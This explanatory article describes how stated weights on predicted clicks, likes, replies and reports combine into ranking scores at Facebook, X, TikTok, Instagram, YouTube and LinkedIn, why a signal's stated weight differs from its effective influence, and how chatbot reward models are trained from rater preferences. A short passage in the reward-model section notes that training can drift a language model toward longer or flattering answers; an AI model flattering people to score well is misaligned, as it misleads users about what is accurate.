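# How the weights on clicks, likes, shares and ratings decide what ranking systems and reward models optimise

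## From user reactions to a score

A ranking system is software that decides which items a person sees and in what order. Ranking systems produce social media feeds, suggested videos and search results. One that picks items to suit the person, without a search query, is usually called a recommender system. Companies that build chatbots, which write text instead of sorting it, tune them on much the same data: what people click, like, share, report or rate.

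The designers of a feed may ultimately want posts that people find worth their time, and the designers of a chatbot want answers that are correct and useful. This is the target, and nobody can record it directly. A company can record signals, which are user reactions such as a click, a reply or a thumbs-up. The word also covers reactions that a model has only predicted. A proxy is whatever signal or mix of signals the system optimises in place of the target. Facebook (2021), in an engineering account of its feed, treated a click on the like button as a "concrete observable signal that an item has value for someone". It often is, but people also like a friend's post out of politeness, and read a good article to the end without pressing anything.

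Proxies can go wrong in less obvious ways. Ranking systems often use dwell time, the time a person spends on an item, as a proxy for satisfaction. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a review by academics and industry researchers, Stray, Halevy and colleagues point out that dwell time will overstate older people's satisfaction if they read more slowly. Surveys measure satisfaction more directly, but a company can survey only a small fraction of its users. Behavioural data is many orders of magnitude more plentiful, so most ranking relies on it.

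### One post on its way into a feed

*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) explains Facebook's system using an imaginary user, Juan. Since Juan last logged in, his friend Saanvi has posted a video of her morning run. Another friend has posted a photo of his dog, a Page that Juan follows has published an article on how to view the Milky Way, and a cooking group has added four sourdough recipes.

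The system first collects the candidates, which are all the posts it could show him. These number more than a thousand and include everything new from his friends, groups and Pages, posts from earlier sessions that he never got to, and posts he has already seen that have since started a conversation among his friends. Some feeds also include posts from accounts the user does not follow. For X's For You feed, a model retrieves these posts by their similarity to the user's past activity. On Facebook, the system next checks the candidates for harmful content, and then a lightweight model cuts the pool to about 500 posts so that slower, more accurate models can process them.

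Those models estimate the probability of each reaction the company tracks, such as Juan liking Saanvi's video or commenting on it. The inputs are facts about the post and about Juan. The video is recent and he often comments on her posts, so the estimate for a like is high. If he has engaged with more videos than photos, the estimate for the dog photo may be fairly low. In the documentation for its published code, X (2026) lists fifteen predicted reactions, including liking, reposting, pausing on the post, following its author, muting the author and reporting the post.

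Fifteen predictions do not yet make an order. Juan may be likelier to like the running video and likelier to comment on the Milky Way article, and the system needs a rule for combining the two. That rule is the scoring formula. Social Media Today reprinted the one that Facebook gave in 2021, which without its subscripts for post, viewer and time reads:

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

V is the score, each Y is a predicted reaction, and each w is the stated weight that multiplies it. In Facebook's full version the weights also have subscripts, so they could differ between viewers. Other companies use the same form. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) quotes a formula from leaked TikTok documents that adds up weighted predictions for a like, a comment, the playing time and whether the user plays the video at all. X gives negative weights to reactions such as blocking and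 reporting, so a post likely to provoke them ranks lower.

Facebook then sorts the 500 posts by score. A final pass adjusts the order for variety, so that Juan does not get several videos in a row. All of this happens in the second or so the feed takes to load.

A small example with invented numbers shows how much one weight can affect the score. Suppose the formula uses only likes and comments, and a like has a weight of 1.

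| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment weighs 4 | Score if a comment weighs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running video | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Milky Way article | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

With a comment weight of 4 the video ranks first, and with a weight of 6 the article does, even though Juan and the posts are the same. At a weight of 5, both posts score 0.40. Doubling both weights would not change the order, because in a plain sum like this one only the ratio between the weights affects the ranking.

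The scores have no unit, so multiplying a tweet's score does not multiply its reach by the same amount. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made this point for the Knight First Amendment Institute after Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023. The code multiplied the scores of tweets from paying subscribers by two to four. The gain in reach could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, depending on the user and the tweet, and Narayanan called it completely incorrect to conclude that those tweets reached two to four times as many people. Only Twitter could know the actual gain, and only if it had run an A/B test, in which a company shows randomly chosen users one version of a system and everyone else another, then compares what the two groups do. Such tests are also one of the main things employees use to choose the weights.

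### One answer on its way through a reward model

Now suppose somebody asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a lot of text to continue whatever text it receives. With only that training, the model may produce a good answer, a rambling one or a list of further questions about rice. To make good answers more likely, developers commonly use human judgements in a three-step process.

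The language model writes two replies to the rice question, and a rater picks the better one. One reply may be short and correct, and the other longer and friendlier with a mistake in the middle. The developers collect such choices over many questions.

A second model, called the reward model, learns from the raters' choices. It takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. Its developers train it so that the answers raters preferred tend to get higher numbers than the answers they rejected. It can then score answers that no person has read, which is useful because the next step needs far more scores than raters could supply.

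During training, the language model writes a new answer, the reward model scores it, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more probable. Over many rounds, its answers drift towards whatever the reward model scores highly. The person who asks about rice next year will normally have no contact with the reward model, because it is used in training, before the product comes out.

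Nobody in this process writes down how much friendliness should count against accuracy. If raters tend to pick the longer of two answers, the reward model will probably learn to prefer length, even if nobody wanted it to. A learned weight is the influence a feature gains when a model is fitted to data. Developers often set other weights by hand later, because they may add together several scores, called reward signals, during training. These might come from a reward model for helpfulness, another for safety, and an automatic check that a piece of code runs. Developers then have to decide how much each signal counts.

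### One number

The feed and the chatbot both reduce several imperfect signals to one number. The optimiser, which is a sorting step in the feed and a training procedure in the chatbot, receives only that number. In the example above, a comment weight of 5 gives both posts a score of 0.40. Three quarters of the video's score comes from likes and three quarters of the article's comes from comments, but the sorting step receives only the totals. Similarly, a reward model may give an answer the same high score because it is right or because it flatters the person who asked, and the training procedure receives only the score.

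How much harm this does depends on how closely each signal follows the target. Milli and colleagues use the term "value-faithfulness" for how much more likely a user is to give a particular reaction to an item they value more than to one they value less. In their example, a like is more value-faithful than a click because people click on many things they turn out not to value. Similarly, if a rater comparing two answers about rice cannot spot the mistake in the friendlier one, the rater's choice carries little information about accuracy.

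A feed uses its score to choose among posts that other people have written, so a change to a weight can take effect the next time the feed loads. A reward model's score is used to train the language model that writes the responses. If the score is wrong, the error ends up in the language model itself, and removing it requires further training or a return to an earlier version.

### Early hand-written formulas

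Facebook launched its News Feed in September 2006, and employees at first adjusted the ranking by hand. Chris Cox, the company's vice president of product, later described "turning knobs" to move photos up a little and stories from outside apps down a little, often in response to angry emails. According to MarTech's August 2013 article *EdgeRank Is Dead*, businesses began opening Pages in late 2007, feeds grew crowded, and Facebook moved to a formula it called EdgeRank.

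EdgeRank scored each interaction with a post by multiplying three factors: affinity (the closeness between the user and the post's source), weight (set by the type of action) and decay (based on the action's age). It then added up the results, so a recent comment by a close friend could raise a post's score much more than an old like from an acquaintance. EdgeRank weighted actions that people had already taken, whereas the formulas that Facebook and X described later weight predictions about the particular viewer.

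Outsiders had to guess at the numbers. In May 2011, The Next Web (2011) used an experiment by The Daily Beast, a news site, to help explain the three ingredients, but conceded that only insiders knew exactly how the formula worked. By then Facebook was probably already replacing it. MarTech reported in 2013 that Facebook had stopped using the formula's name internally about two and a half years earlier, when it began to rank with machine learning. Lars Backstrom, Facebook's engineering manager for ranking, said the new model had up to 100,000 weights. Most of these must have applied to inputs to the predictions, since Facebook had far fewer than 100,000 kinds of reaction to weigh.

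YouTube's best-known change of this period was its switch from views to watch time as a proxy. It had designed its search and suggestion features to increase views, and a view begins with a click. In the post *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube admitted that this had rewarded videos that were good at attracting clicks, such as those with suggestive thumbnails. The company switched its suggested videos to watch time in March 2012 and explained the switch to creators in August, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*. On 12 October, YouTube (2012) announced the same change for search.

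Under the new measure, YouTube optimised for how much a suggestion added to the whole viewing session, including the videos watched afterwards. Creators had already begun to adapt. Some cut their videos shorter to keep a larger share of viewers to the end, while others stretched them to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that their tactic might not work.

YouTube called the results positive, citing less clicking, more watching and an immediate rise in the time people spent on the site. This is good evidence that the system increased watch time, its new proxy, but weaker evidence that it made viewers more satisfied, because YouTube assumed that people who watch more are happier with what they have found. The same post noted that longer viewing brought more opportunities for revenue, which gave the company a second reason to like the measure. Unlike a count of views, watch time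 did at least penalise videos that people opened and abandoned at once.

### Three kinds of hidden weight

People who complain that an algorithm's weights are hidden may mean quite different things by it, and the remedies differ too.

Often the company has not disclosed the weights. Twitter's release in 2023 was, by Narayanan's account for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula. The formula was missing from the released code because staff change the weights too often to keep them there, so Twitter had to publish them separately. X's documentation from May 2026 gives the formula and all fifteen reactions but no values for the weights. In August 2026 X released the parameters that weigh the signals, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, but it withheld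 the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. Publishing the weights ends this kind of secrecy for as long as the company keeps the published numbers up to date.

Published weights can also mislead, because signals differ in scale and frequency. A large weight on a rare reaction may move the ranking less than a small weight on a common one. Lada and colleagues mention that a reaction a person hardly ever makes plays a minimal role in that person's feed, because its predicted value is close to zero. A signal's effective weight is how much it actually moves the ranking, and nobody can work that out from the stated weights alone.

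Some weights exist only inside a trained model. X says that it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its system and uses one large model to predict relevance from a user's history. The formula on top still multiplies fifteen predictions by fifteen weights, but nobody at X chose how much a user's last reply affects the prediction of the next one. Publishing the code does not reveal this either. Twitter withheld its trained models in 2023, saying that releasing them would violate users' privacy, and without them outsiders could not work out why a given tweet had reached a given person. Even someone with full access to a reward model's file would find only a mass of internal numbers, none of them labelled "politeness" or "accuracy". To find out how much politeness counts, they would have to give the model pairs of answers that differ in little else and compare the scores.

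## Why a stated weight is not a signal's real influence

Suppose a feed gives likes a weight of 1 and shares a weight of 100, and its model predicts that Juan has a 0.1% chance of sharing each post. Shares then add 0.1 to every post's score, so they don't affect the order, and the feed sorts entirely by likes. A signal can change the order of two posts only if its predicted value differs between them.

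The standard deviation measures how much a set of numbers varies, and is roughly the typical distance from the average. When signals are uncorrelated, so that a high value on one gives no hint about the others, a signal's effective weight is its stated weight (w) multiplied by its standard deviation (σ):

effective weight = w × σ

The result is in the same units as the score and is roughly how far the signal typically pushes a post above or below the average. In a feed, σ has to be the standard deviation across the posts competing for a place in one person's feed, because those are the posts the system sorts. If someone likes nearly everything, the system will predict a high chance of a like on every post, so those predictions will have little effect on the order of that person's feed. A signal with the same stated weight for everyone can therefore have a different effective weight for each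 user.

### What statisticians found in league tables

Composite indicators, such as university league tables and the United Nations' Human Development Index, combine measurements in the same way that a feed's scoring formula combines predicted reactions. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) found in *Ratings and rankings* that the weights in such indicators hardly ever match the importance of the measurements.

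Their opening example is a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally when she evaluates her staff. She gives each a weight of one third. However, the publication scores have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) If the three are uncorrelated, each one's share of the variance in the final score is:

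share = w²σ² ÷ (the sum of w²σ² over all the signals)

Publications account for 7/9 (78%) of the variance, and teaching and administration for 1/9 each. (The 2011 version of the paper gives 1/63 for these two, which doesn't fit its formula.) Because the shares use squares, they exaggerate the gap between the effective weights. Publications have seven times teaching's share of the variance, but only about 2.6 times its effective weight.

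The dean can fix this by standardising, which means dividing each measurement by its standard deviation before adding them up. Builders of indicators more often rescale each measurement to run from 0 to 1, which leaves the spreads unequal. Predicted probabilities also have unequal spreads, even though they all lie between 0 and 1. In one feed, the predictions for likes might range up to 0.4 while no prediction for reports exceeds 0.001.

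Standardising does not deal with correlation. In the second version of the example, the dean has standardised all three measurements, but people who score well on teaching also tend to score well on administration, with a correlation of 0.7. (A correlation of 1 means that two measurements move in lockstep, 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means that one rises exactly as the other falls.) A good teacher now usually gets a second push from administration. Teaching's effective weight has to include that push:

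effective weight of signal 1 = w₁σ₁ + ρ₁₂w₂σ₂ + ρ₁₃w₃σ₃ + …

Here ρ₁₂ is the correlation between signals 1 and 2. Publications still get 1/3, while teaching gets 1/3 + 0.7 × 1/3, or 0.57. Taken alone, publications account for 23% of the variance in the final score, and teaching and administration for 66% each. These percentages add up to more than 100 because teaching and administration overlap. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a member of staff complaining that research has become dispensable, and by their measure teaching does count nearly three times as much as publications. To make all three equal, the dean would need weights of about 0.46 for publications and 0.27 for each of the others.

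The mismatch also appears in real rankings. For the 2008 university ranking from Times Higher Education, Paruolo and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in the final score went with each indicator. These are their estimates from straight-line fits:

| Indicator | Stated weight | Variation in the score that goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Review by academics | 40% | 77% |
| Review by recruiters | 10% | 45% |
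| Ratio of teachers to students | 20% | 19% |
| Citations per member of faculty | 20% | 38% |
| International students | 5% | 16% |
| International staff | 5% | 10% |

The opinion of recruiters had half the stated weight of the teacher–student ratio and more than twice its influence.

Choosing better weights can't always fix this. Paruolo and colleagues started from the importance that the builders wanted each signal to have and solved for the weights that would produce it. For most of the six indicators they studied, some of the resulting weights were negative, so no set of non-negative weights would have worked. Suppose two signals have a correlation of 0.9, and the designer wants the second to track the final score only half as closely as the first does. Even with a weight of zero, the second signal will have a correlation of 0.9 with the score, because it moves with the first. Only a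 negative weight could weaken the link further.

The phrase "effective weight" comes from psychometrics. In 1968, Stanley and Wang defined a version of it as the covariance between a weighted signal and the total, divided by the total's variance. Paruolo and colleagues object that this number can be negative, so it cannot be a share of anything, and that it assumes straight-line relationships, which the indicators they studied often lacked. For a feed, the possibility of a negative result is useful, because a signal with a positive stated weight may go with lower scores.

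### X's weights in 2023 and 2026

The table below compares the weights that X published in 2023, when it was still called Twitter, with those of August 2026. The 2023 values, which replaced an earlier set that Twitter had put online, are as reported in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* and on the web page *Engagement Weight Calculator*. The 2026 values are from *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026), an agency's guide to the new code. A dash means that year's list has no such weight.

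| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | – |
| Copying the post's link | – | 20 |
| Quoting the post | – | 5 |
| Sharing by direct message | – | 5 |
| Following the author | – | 4 |
| Sharing in another way | – | 2 |
| Negative feedback, as one signal | −74 | – |
| Blocking the author | – | −31.2 |
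| Marking "not interested" | – | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | – | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

The other positive weights in the 2026 list are small. A click has a weight of 0.4 and opening a link has 0.2. Four reactions have 0.05 each: expanding a photo, opening a video, watching a video of at least ten seconds for long enough to count, and clicking on a quoted post. Dwell time has 0.004. A visit to the author's profile has a weight of zero.

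According to X's own explanations, these weights depend partly on how common each action is. *Engagement Weight Calculator* quotes the README file from the 2023 code, which says Twitter first set the weights so that each weighted probability would contribute about equally to the score on average, then adjusted them to improve platform metrics. Under the original rule, a reaction that is 25 times rarer than a like needs 25 times the weight. Foreground Digital paraphrases a comment in the 2026 code as saying that the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often people do it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, another article on the code, explains that a rare action needs a large weight for its tiny predicted probability to affect the score, while common actions need less amplification.

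The 2023 rule equalised average contributions, which isn't quite the same as equalising effective weights. Two signals can contribute the same amount on average even if one varies much more from post to post. Still, rare reactions usually have a low average and a small spread in absolute terms, so the rule probably brought the effective weights closer together than equal stated weights would have.

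Because each weight mixes value with frequency, nobody can infer X's priorities from the list alone. The weight on replies fell from 13.5 to 5. X may have decided that replies matter less, but replies may also have become more common relative to likes, or the new model may predict higher probabilities for them. In either of the last two cases, a smaller weight could have the same effect as before. The change in the weight on reports, from −369 to −234, has the same possible explanations. The list also penalises muting an author more than blocking one, although blocking is more drastic. Frequency could explain this if people on X block more often than they mute, but the weights alone aren't enough to tell.

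### One report and 468 likes

After the August release, people claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* calls this a myth. People had read the 2023 numbers in much the same way. In *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics described a reply as worth 27 retweets, apparently using weights that Twitter soon replaced.

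But the formula multiplies each weight by a predicted probability, which can't be higher than 1. Likes can therefore add at most 0.5 to a post's score, even if the post receives 468 of them.

An example with invented probabilities shows what a report prediction actually does. It uses the 2026 weights and leaves out all the other reactions.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score |
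|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.0700 |
| B, no risk of a report | 0.04 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.0800 |
| B, slight risk of a report | 0.04 | 0.012 | 0.0001 | 0.0566 |

Post A scores 0.07, with 0.05 from likes and 0.02 from replies. Post B scores 0.08, with 0.02 from likes and 0.06 from replies, so it ranks first. If the model also predicts a one in 10,000 chance that this viewer will report B, B's score falls by 0.0234 to 0.0566, which puts it below A even though nobody has reported it. Another viewer with a lower predicted chance of reporting B may still see it first.

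The number 468 does have a correct use. Paruolo and colleagues point out that the ratio of two weights gives the rate at which one variable can make up for another. Here, it means that a rise of 0.0001 in the chance of a report cancels a rise of 0.0468 in the chance of a like. For B to get back to 0.08, this viewer's chance of liking it would have to go from 0.04 to 0.0868. This is a statement about equal-sized changes in two probabilities. It gives no indication of how large the changes usually are, and for that one needs the standard deviations. Suppose, again with invented values, that they are as follows:

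| Signal | Stated weight | Standard deviation | Effective weight | Share of variance if uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0250 | 40% |
| Reply | 5 | 0.004 | 0.0200 | 25% |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.0234 | 35% |

The stated weights for reports and likes differ by a factor of 468, but their effective weights are almost the same size, with the one for likes slightly larger. Reports could matter much more or hardly at all if the standard deviations, which aren't in the list of weights, were different.

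When a reaction is rare, even the standard deviation is an incomplete measure of its influence. The model probably predicts almost no chance of a report for most posts and a noticeably higher chance for a few. Reports would then not change the order of most pairs of posts, but would largely determine where the few risky ones rank. In the example, B's score reaches zero when its chance of a report is about 3.4 in 10,000. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X compresses negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, so those posts keep their order among themselves but rank below all the others.

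Foreground Digital opens its guide by warning that the weights apply to predicted actions, and correctly tells readers that a forwarded link does not count as forty likes. But a few paragraphs later it applies the weights to actual actions, claiming that one report, mute or "not interested" outweighs "a big pile of likes". The weights don't support this any more than they support the figure of 468. Actual reports may still hurt a post in other ways. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that they could affect moderation or the data X uses to train its prediction model, neither of which is part of the published formula.

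Units can be as misleading as frequency. Dwell time has the smallest nonzero weight on the 2026 list, 0.004, but that weight applies to each predicted second, and the number of seconds can exceed 1. If the predictions for one person's posts had a standard deviation of 10 seconds, an invented figure, dwell time would have an effective weight of 0.04, more than any of the three signals in the table above. X's model may rescale its predictions before it applies the weight. Still, sorting the list by stated weight would put dwell time near the bottom, which could badly understate its influence.

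Correlation between signals can also change their effective weights. Some posts draw many replies because they make people angry, and people may also be more likely to report them. Suppose the predictions for replies and reports have a correlation of 0.5, and likes are unrelated to either. The effective weight of replies is then 0.020 − 0.5 × 0.0234, or 0.0083, less than half its value without the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, it would fall slightly below zero, and posts with high predicted replies would on average rank a little lower than others, even though replies have a stated weight of +5. If replies were instead positively correlated with likes, the effective weights of both would rise.

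Profile visits have a weight of zero, so a visit adds nothing to a post's score. But posts that send people to the author's profile may also be the ones that lead them to follow the author, which has a weight of 4, so these posts could still rank well. Foreground Digital's conclusion that a visit is worth nothing to a post's reach therefore doesn't follow from the weight alone.

### Several weights for the same reaction

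The stated weight of a reply varies between posts. X adds 15 to the reply weight for an original post when the viewer and the poster follow each other, which brings the weight to 20. This bonus mainly helps posts that the viewer is more likely to answer. If the chance of a reply is 0.001, the bonus adds 0.015 to the score, and if it is 0.02, the bonus adds 0.3.

After the sum, X also multiplies the score by 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and for replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow. This has the same effect as multiplying every weight in the score by 0.75. The effective weight on the chance of a reply is therefore 20 for an original post by a mutual follower, 5 for one by an account that the viewer follows but that doesn't follow back, and 3.75 for a post by an account the viewer doesn't follow.

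If the ranked set contains several posts by one author, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. A fourth post would need almost three times the predicted reactions of the first to get the same score. The reduction doesn't change the balance between likes and replies within a post, but it makes both count for less when the post is ranked against others.

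### When the weights hardly matter

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes found that a designer doesn't necessarily have to get every weight exactly right. He compared several ways of predicting outcomes such as students' grades and psychiatric diagnoses. Each method combined a handful of measurements into a weighted sum, and he checked how well the sum correlated with the actual outcome.

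One of the studies used ten measurements of each of 90 first-year graduate students in psychology at the University of Illinois, including test scores, college grades and ratings by other students. Eighty fellow students predicted the graduate grades from these measurements, with an average correlation of 0.33. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan then drew 10,000 sets of random weights, fixing only the sign of each so that a measurement expected to go with higher grades would count in a student's favour. Predictions using the random weights had an average correlation of 0.51. Equal weights reached 0.60, better than the 0.57 that statistically fitted weights achieved on new data.

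Fitted weights did worse than equal ones partly because the samples were small. Dawes estimates that a designer needs 15 or 20 observations for each measurement before fitting is worthwhile. A large platform records more than enough reactions, but it can't measure the outcome it really wants, which is another problem for which Dawes recommends simple weights. Twitter's original rule, which made each reaction contribute about equally on average, was close to his advice in that respect.

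Dawes attributes the success of crude weights to a "flat maximum": weights near the best ones work almost as well. His example uses two uncorrelated signals, X and Y, measured on the same scale. The formulas X + 2Y and 2X + Y each give double weight to a different signal, but their scores have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y themselves have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the scores rises to 0.93.

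Paruolo and colleagues found a mismatch between weight and influence in the 2008 Shanghai ranking of universities. The ranking weighted each of its six indicators at 10% or 20%, but each one, taken alone, accounted for between 63% and 87% of the variation in the final score. The number of alumni with Nobel prizes, weighted at 10%, had about the same influence as the number of articles in citation indexes, weighted at 20%. Universities that do well on one indicator tend to do well on the others, so moderate changes to the weights would probably leave most of the ranking unchanged.

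Dawes's result depends on conditions that a feed may not meet. The signals have to be standardised first, and he calls equal weights on unstandardised measurements nonsensical. They also must not be negatively correlated. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between the two formulas falls to 0.50, and at −0.8 it falls to zero. A feed that has to choose between posts people enjoy quietly and posts they argue about could have negatively correlated signals, and the weights would then have a large effect on the ranking.

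Equal weights can also hide a judgement that nobody meant to make. Dawes describes a 1970s dispute in Denver over which bullet the police should use. The policymakers could not agree on how to weigh three considerations: a bullet's power to stop an attacker, its risk of causing serious injury, and its risk to bystanders. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, suggested weighting them equally, and the city accepted the resulting choice of bullet. But in the experts' ratings, the risks of injury and of harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, since both depended on how deeply the bullet penetrated. The equal weights therefore counted penetration about twice and stopping power once. This may well have been a good choice, but the policymakers hadn't agreed to it.

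Feeds also differ from admissions and league tables because users see only the top of the ranking. A correlation of 0.80 describes agreement across the whole list, including the hundreds of posts that will never appear. If the scores follow a bell curve, X + 2Y and 2X + Y would agree on only about half of the posts in their top 5%. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the social network X is even more selective, gathering a few thousand candidates, keeping 50 after scoring and showing 35. Two sets of weights that looked nearly interchangeable to Dawes could therefore still fill a person's screen with mostly different posts.

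## How companies set weights by hand

At most companies, employees choose the stated weights. Milli and colleagues say that these employees rely on A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement, and that they have to revisit the weights often because changes elsewhere in the system upset the balance. Two LinkedIn engineers, Varela and Li (2020), note in *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn’s Feed Ranking* that even retraining the same model can shift the best weight, since training is partly random.

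### From a proposal to a launch

Suppose a team at a social network wants to raise the weight on comments from 4 to 6 because users have complained in surveys that they see too few conversations. Stray and colleagues describe the usual steps for such a change, drawing on their experience at several platforms. The team first looks into what could go wrong, such as more quarrels, and picks a metric that should improve. A metric is a total or average over many users, such as time spent per day.

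The team can then try the new weight on old data. If the company has stored its past predictions, an engineer can sort the same posts again with a comment weight of 6 and estimate how people would have reacted to the new order. This is quick and affects no users, but the logs record reactions only to the posts the old ranking showed. LinkedIn built a simulator like this to choose its weight on clicks and found it wasn't enough. According to Varela and Li, the historical data missed new kinds of content such as polls. It also couldn't show how a member who enjoyed the first article in the feed would react to the posts after it.

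An A/B test avoids these problems, but it needs a lot of users. Suppose people comment on 4% of their visits, and the new weight raises this to 4.02%. The company would need about 15 million visits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, even if every visit were independent.

The results often conflict. Comments may go up while time spent goes down, and Stray and colleagues say that employees then negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss. If they agree to launch the change, the company may roll it out gradually and keep a holdback, a group that stays on the old version, to measure longer-term effects. It may also set a guardrail, a limit on how far later changes may lower a metric.

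### The metrics that decide a launch

When people say that a platform "maximises" something, they may mean any of the four levels of objective described below. The distinction comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper came out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute, along with former staff of an eighth platform.

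| Level | Purpose | Usual period | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topline | Goals for a team or the whole company | – | Daily users, revenue, share of views going to posts that break the rules |
| Holdback | Team goals, compared with users who didn't get the new features | 6–12 months | Changes in views, daily users and quality |
| Launch | Deciding whether to release a change | 1–2 weeks | Changes in clicks, views and quality |
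| Value function | Scoring each item | Every time the feed loads | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

The weights belong to the bottom row, but employees choose them for their effect on the row above. Suppose the team with the comment weight of 4 tests two higher values and gets these invented results:

| New comment weight | Comments | Time spent | Users who call their feed worth their time |
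|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +2.0% | −0.4% | +0.3% |
| 8 | +3.5% | −1.2% | −0.5% |

If the company launches whatever brings the most comments, it will choose a weight of 8. If it also refuses to lose more than 1% of time spent, it will choose 6, and if it accepts no loss of time spent, it will stay at 4. All three rules use the same data and the same scoring formula. A company that publishes only its weights therefore doesn't show which rule it used to choose them.

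The metrics vary with the business. For a live-streaming service, *Pantheon* (2025) lists the most important ones as the number of users who click on a stream, the time they spend watching and the digital gifts they send.

### The formulas of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube

TikTok's engineers in Beijing wrote a document called "TikTok Algo 101" to explain the company's ranking to non-technical employees. The New York Times obtained it, and a TikTok spokeswoman confirmed that it was authentic, according to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times*. In slightly tidier notation, the formula that Gizmodo Australia reprinted is:

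P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

Each P is a predicted probability, E is the expected playing time, and each V is presumably the stated weight. The press reports give no values for V, and the document calls the equation "highly simplified".

The last two terms overlap. If the expected playing time counts people who scroll past as zero seconds, it equals the chance of a play multiplied by the expected time once the video is running. The two terms then add up to:

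P(play) × [V(play) + V(playtime) × expected time once playing]

V(play) is a fixed reward for getting someone to start a video, and V(playtime) is a reward for each second they watch. These are close to the two proxies that YouTube switched between in 2012, views and watch time. If V(play) were five times V(playtime), starting a video would add as much to the score as five seconds of watching.

TechRadar's *TikTok secret algorithm is a big 'Duh!'* sums up the document's priorities as retention (whether users keep coming back) and time spent. The formula has no term for retention. It depends on what a person does over days or weeks, so TikTok presumably has to check it in tests.

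Explore, the part of Instagram where people look for new posts, uses a similar formula. An engineering post by Meta (2023) gives its first few terms, which in simpler notation are:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) − w₃ × P(see less) + …

As with X's negative weights, a post loses points if the viewer is likely to ask to see less of its kind. Meta doesn't publish the values, but w₃ is probably large, because negative reactions are rare. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis in which people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Meta says it tunes the weights to find a trade-off that "maximizes our goals without hurting other important metrics", so its staff have to choose the goals first.

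YouTube's 2019 system relied on more machine learning, but people still set the final weights. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network that ranks videos by several competing objectives. The network made separate predictions for engagement and satisfaction, including whether a viewer would like a video and how they would rate it. A second step combined these into one score using weights that engineers tuned manually, as KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019) explains. Milli and colleagues suggest that companies keep this step simple because a short list of weights gives designers a control they can understand. Staff can also allow for the ways creators might exploit a weight, which automated methods usually can't.

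### Searching for weights automatically

Trying every combination of values soon becomes impossible as components are added. Facebook's search ranking had about 20 components by 2022, and testing just two values for each would give more than a million combinations. *piRank* (2022), a paper on that system, calls tuning all the components manually "not practical".

Engineers can treat choosing weights as a search for the highest point of an unknown function. The input is a set of weights, and the output is a metric such as the share of visits with a comment. Each A/B test measures the function at one point, with some error.

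Bayesian optimisation is a method for choosing which set of weights to test next. It starts with a few scattered tests and fits a statistical model to the results. The model is commonly a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar weights have similar effects. It estimates the metric for every possible set of weights, including untested ones, and gives a range of uncertainty for each estimate.

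Thompson sampling is one way to choose the next test. The software randomly draws one curve that is consistent with the results so far, finds its highest point and tests the weights there. The possible curves differ widely in regions with little data, and some of them peak there, so the software occasionally tests those regions. As results come in, more of the curves peak in the same place, and eventually the search can stop.

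In 2018, Deepak Agarwal and other LinkedIn researchers described using this method for the company's feed. The Morning Paper's *Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems* (2018), a summary of their work, lists three metrics: the share of visits in which a member liked, commented on or shared something ("viral actions"), the share in which the member was active on the feed, and the share in which the member applied for a recommended job. LinkedIn wanted to maximise viral actions without lowering either of the other metrics by more than 1%.

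The search needs a single number to maximise, so the researchers folded the limits into it:

objective = viral actions + λ₁ × (1 if the first limit holds, otherwise 0) + λ₂ × (1 if the second limit holds, otherwise 0)

In practice a smooth curve replaces the jump from 0 to 1. The share of visits with a viral action can't exceed 1, so if λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1, a setting that stays within both limits will score higher than any setting that breaks one. A loss of 0.9% in job applications then carries no penalty, while a loss of 1.1% practically rules a setting out, however many viral actions it brings. LinkedIn's staff chose the 1% limit, and the software finds the weights.

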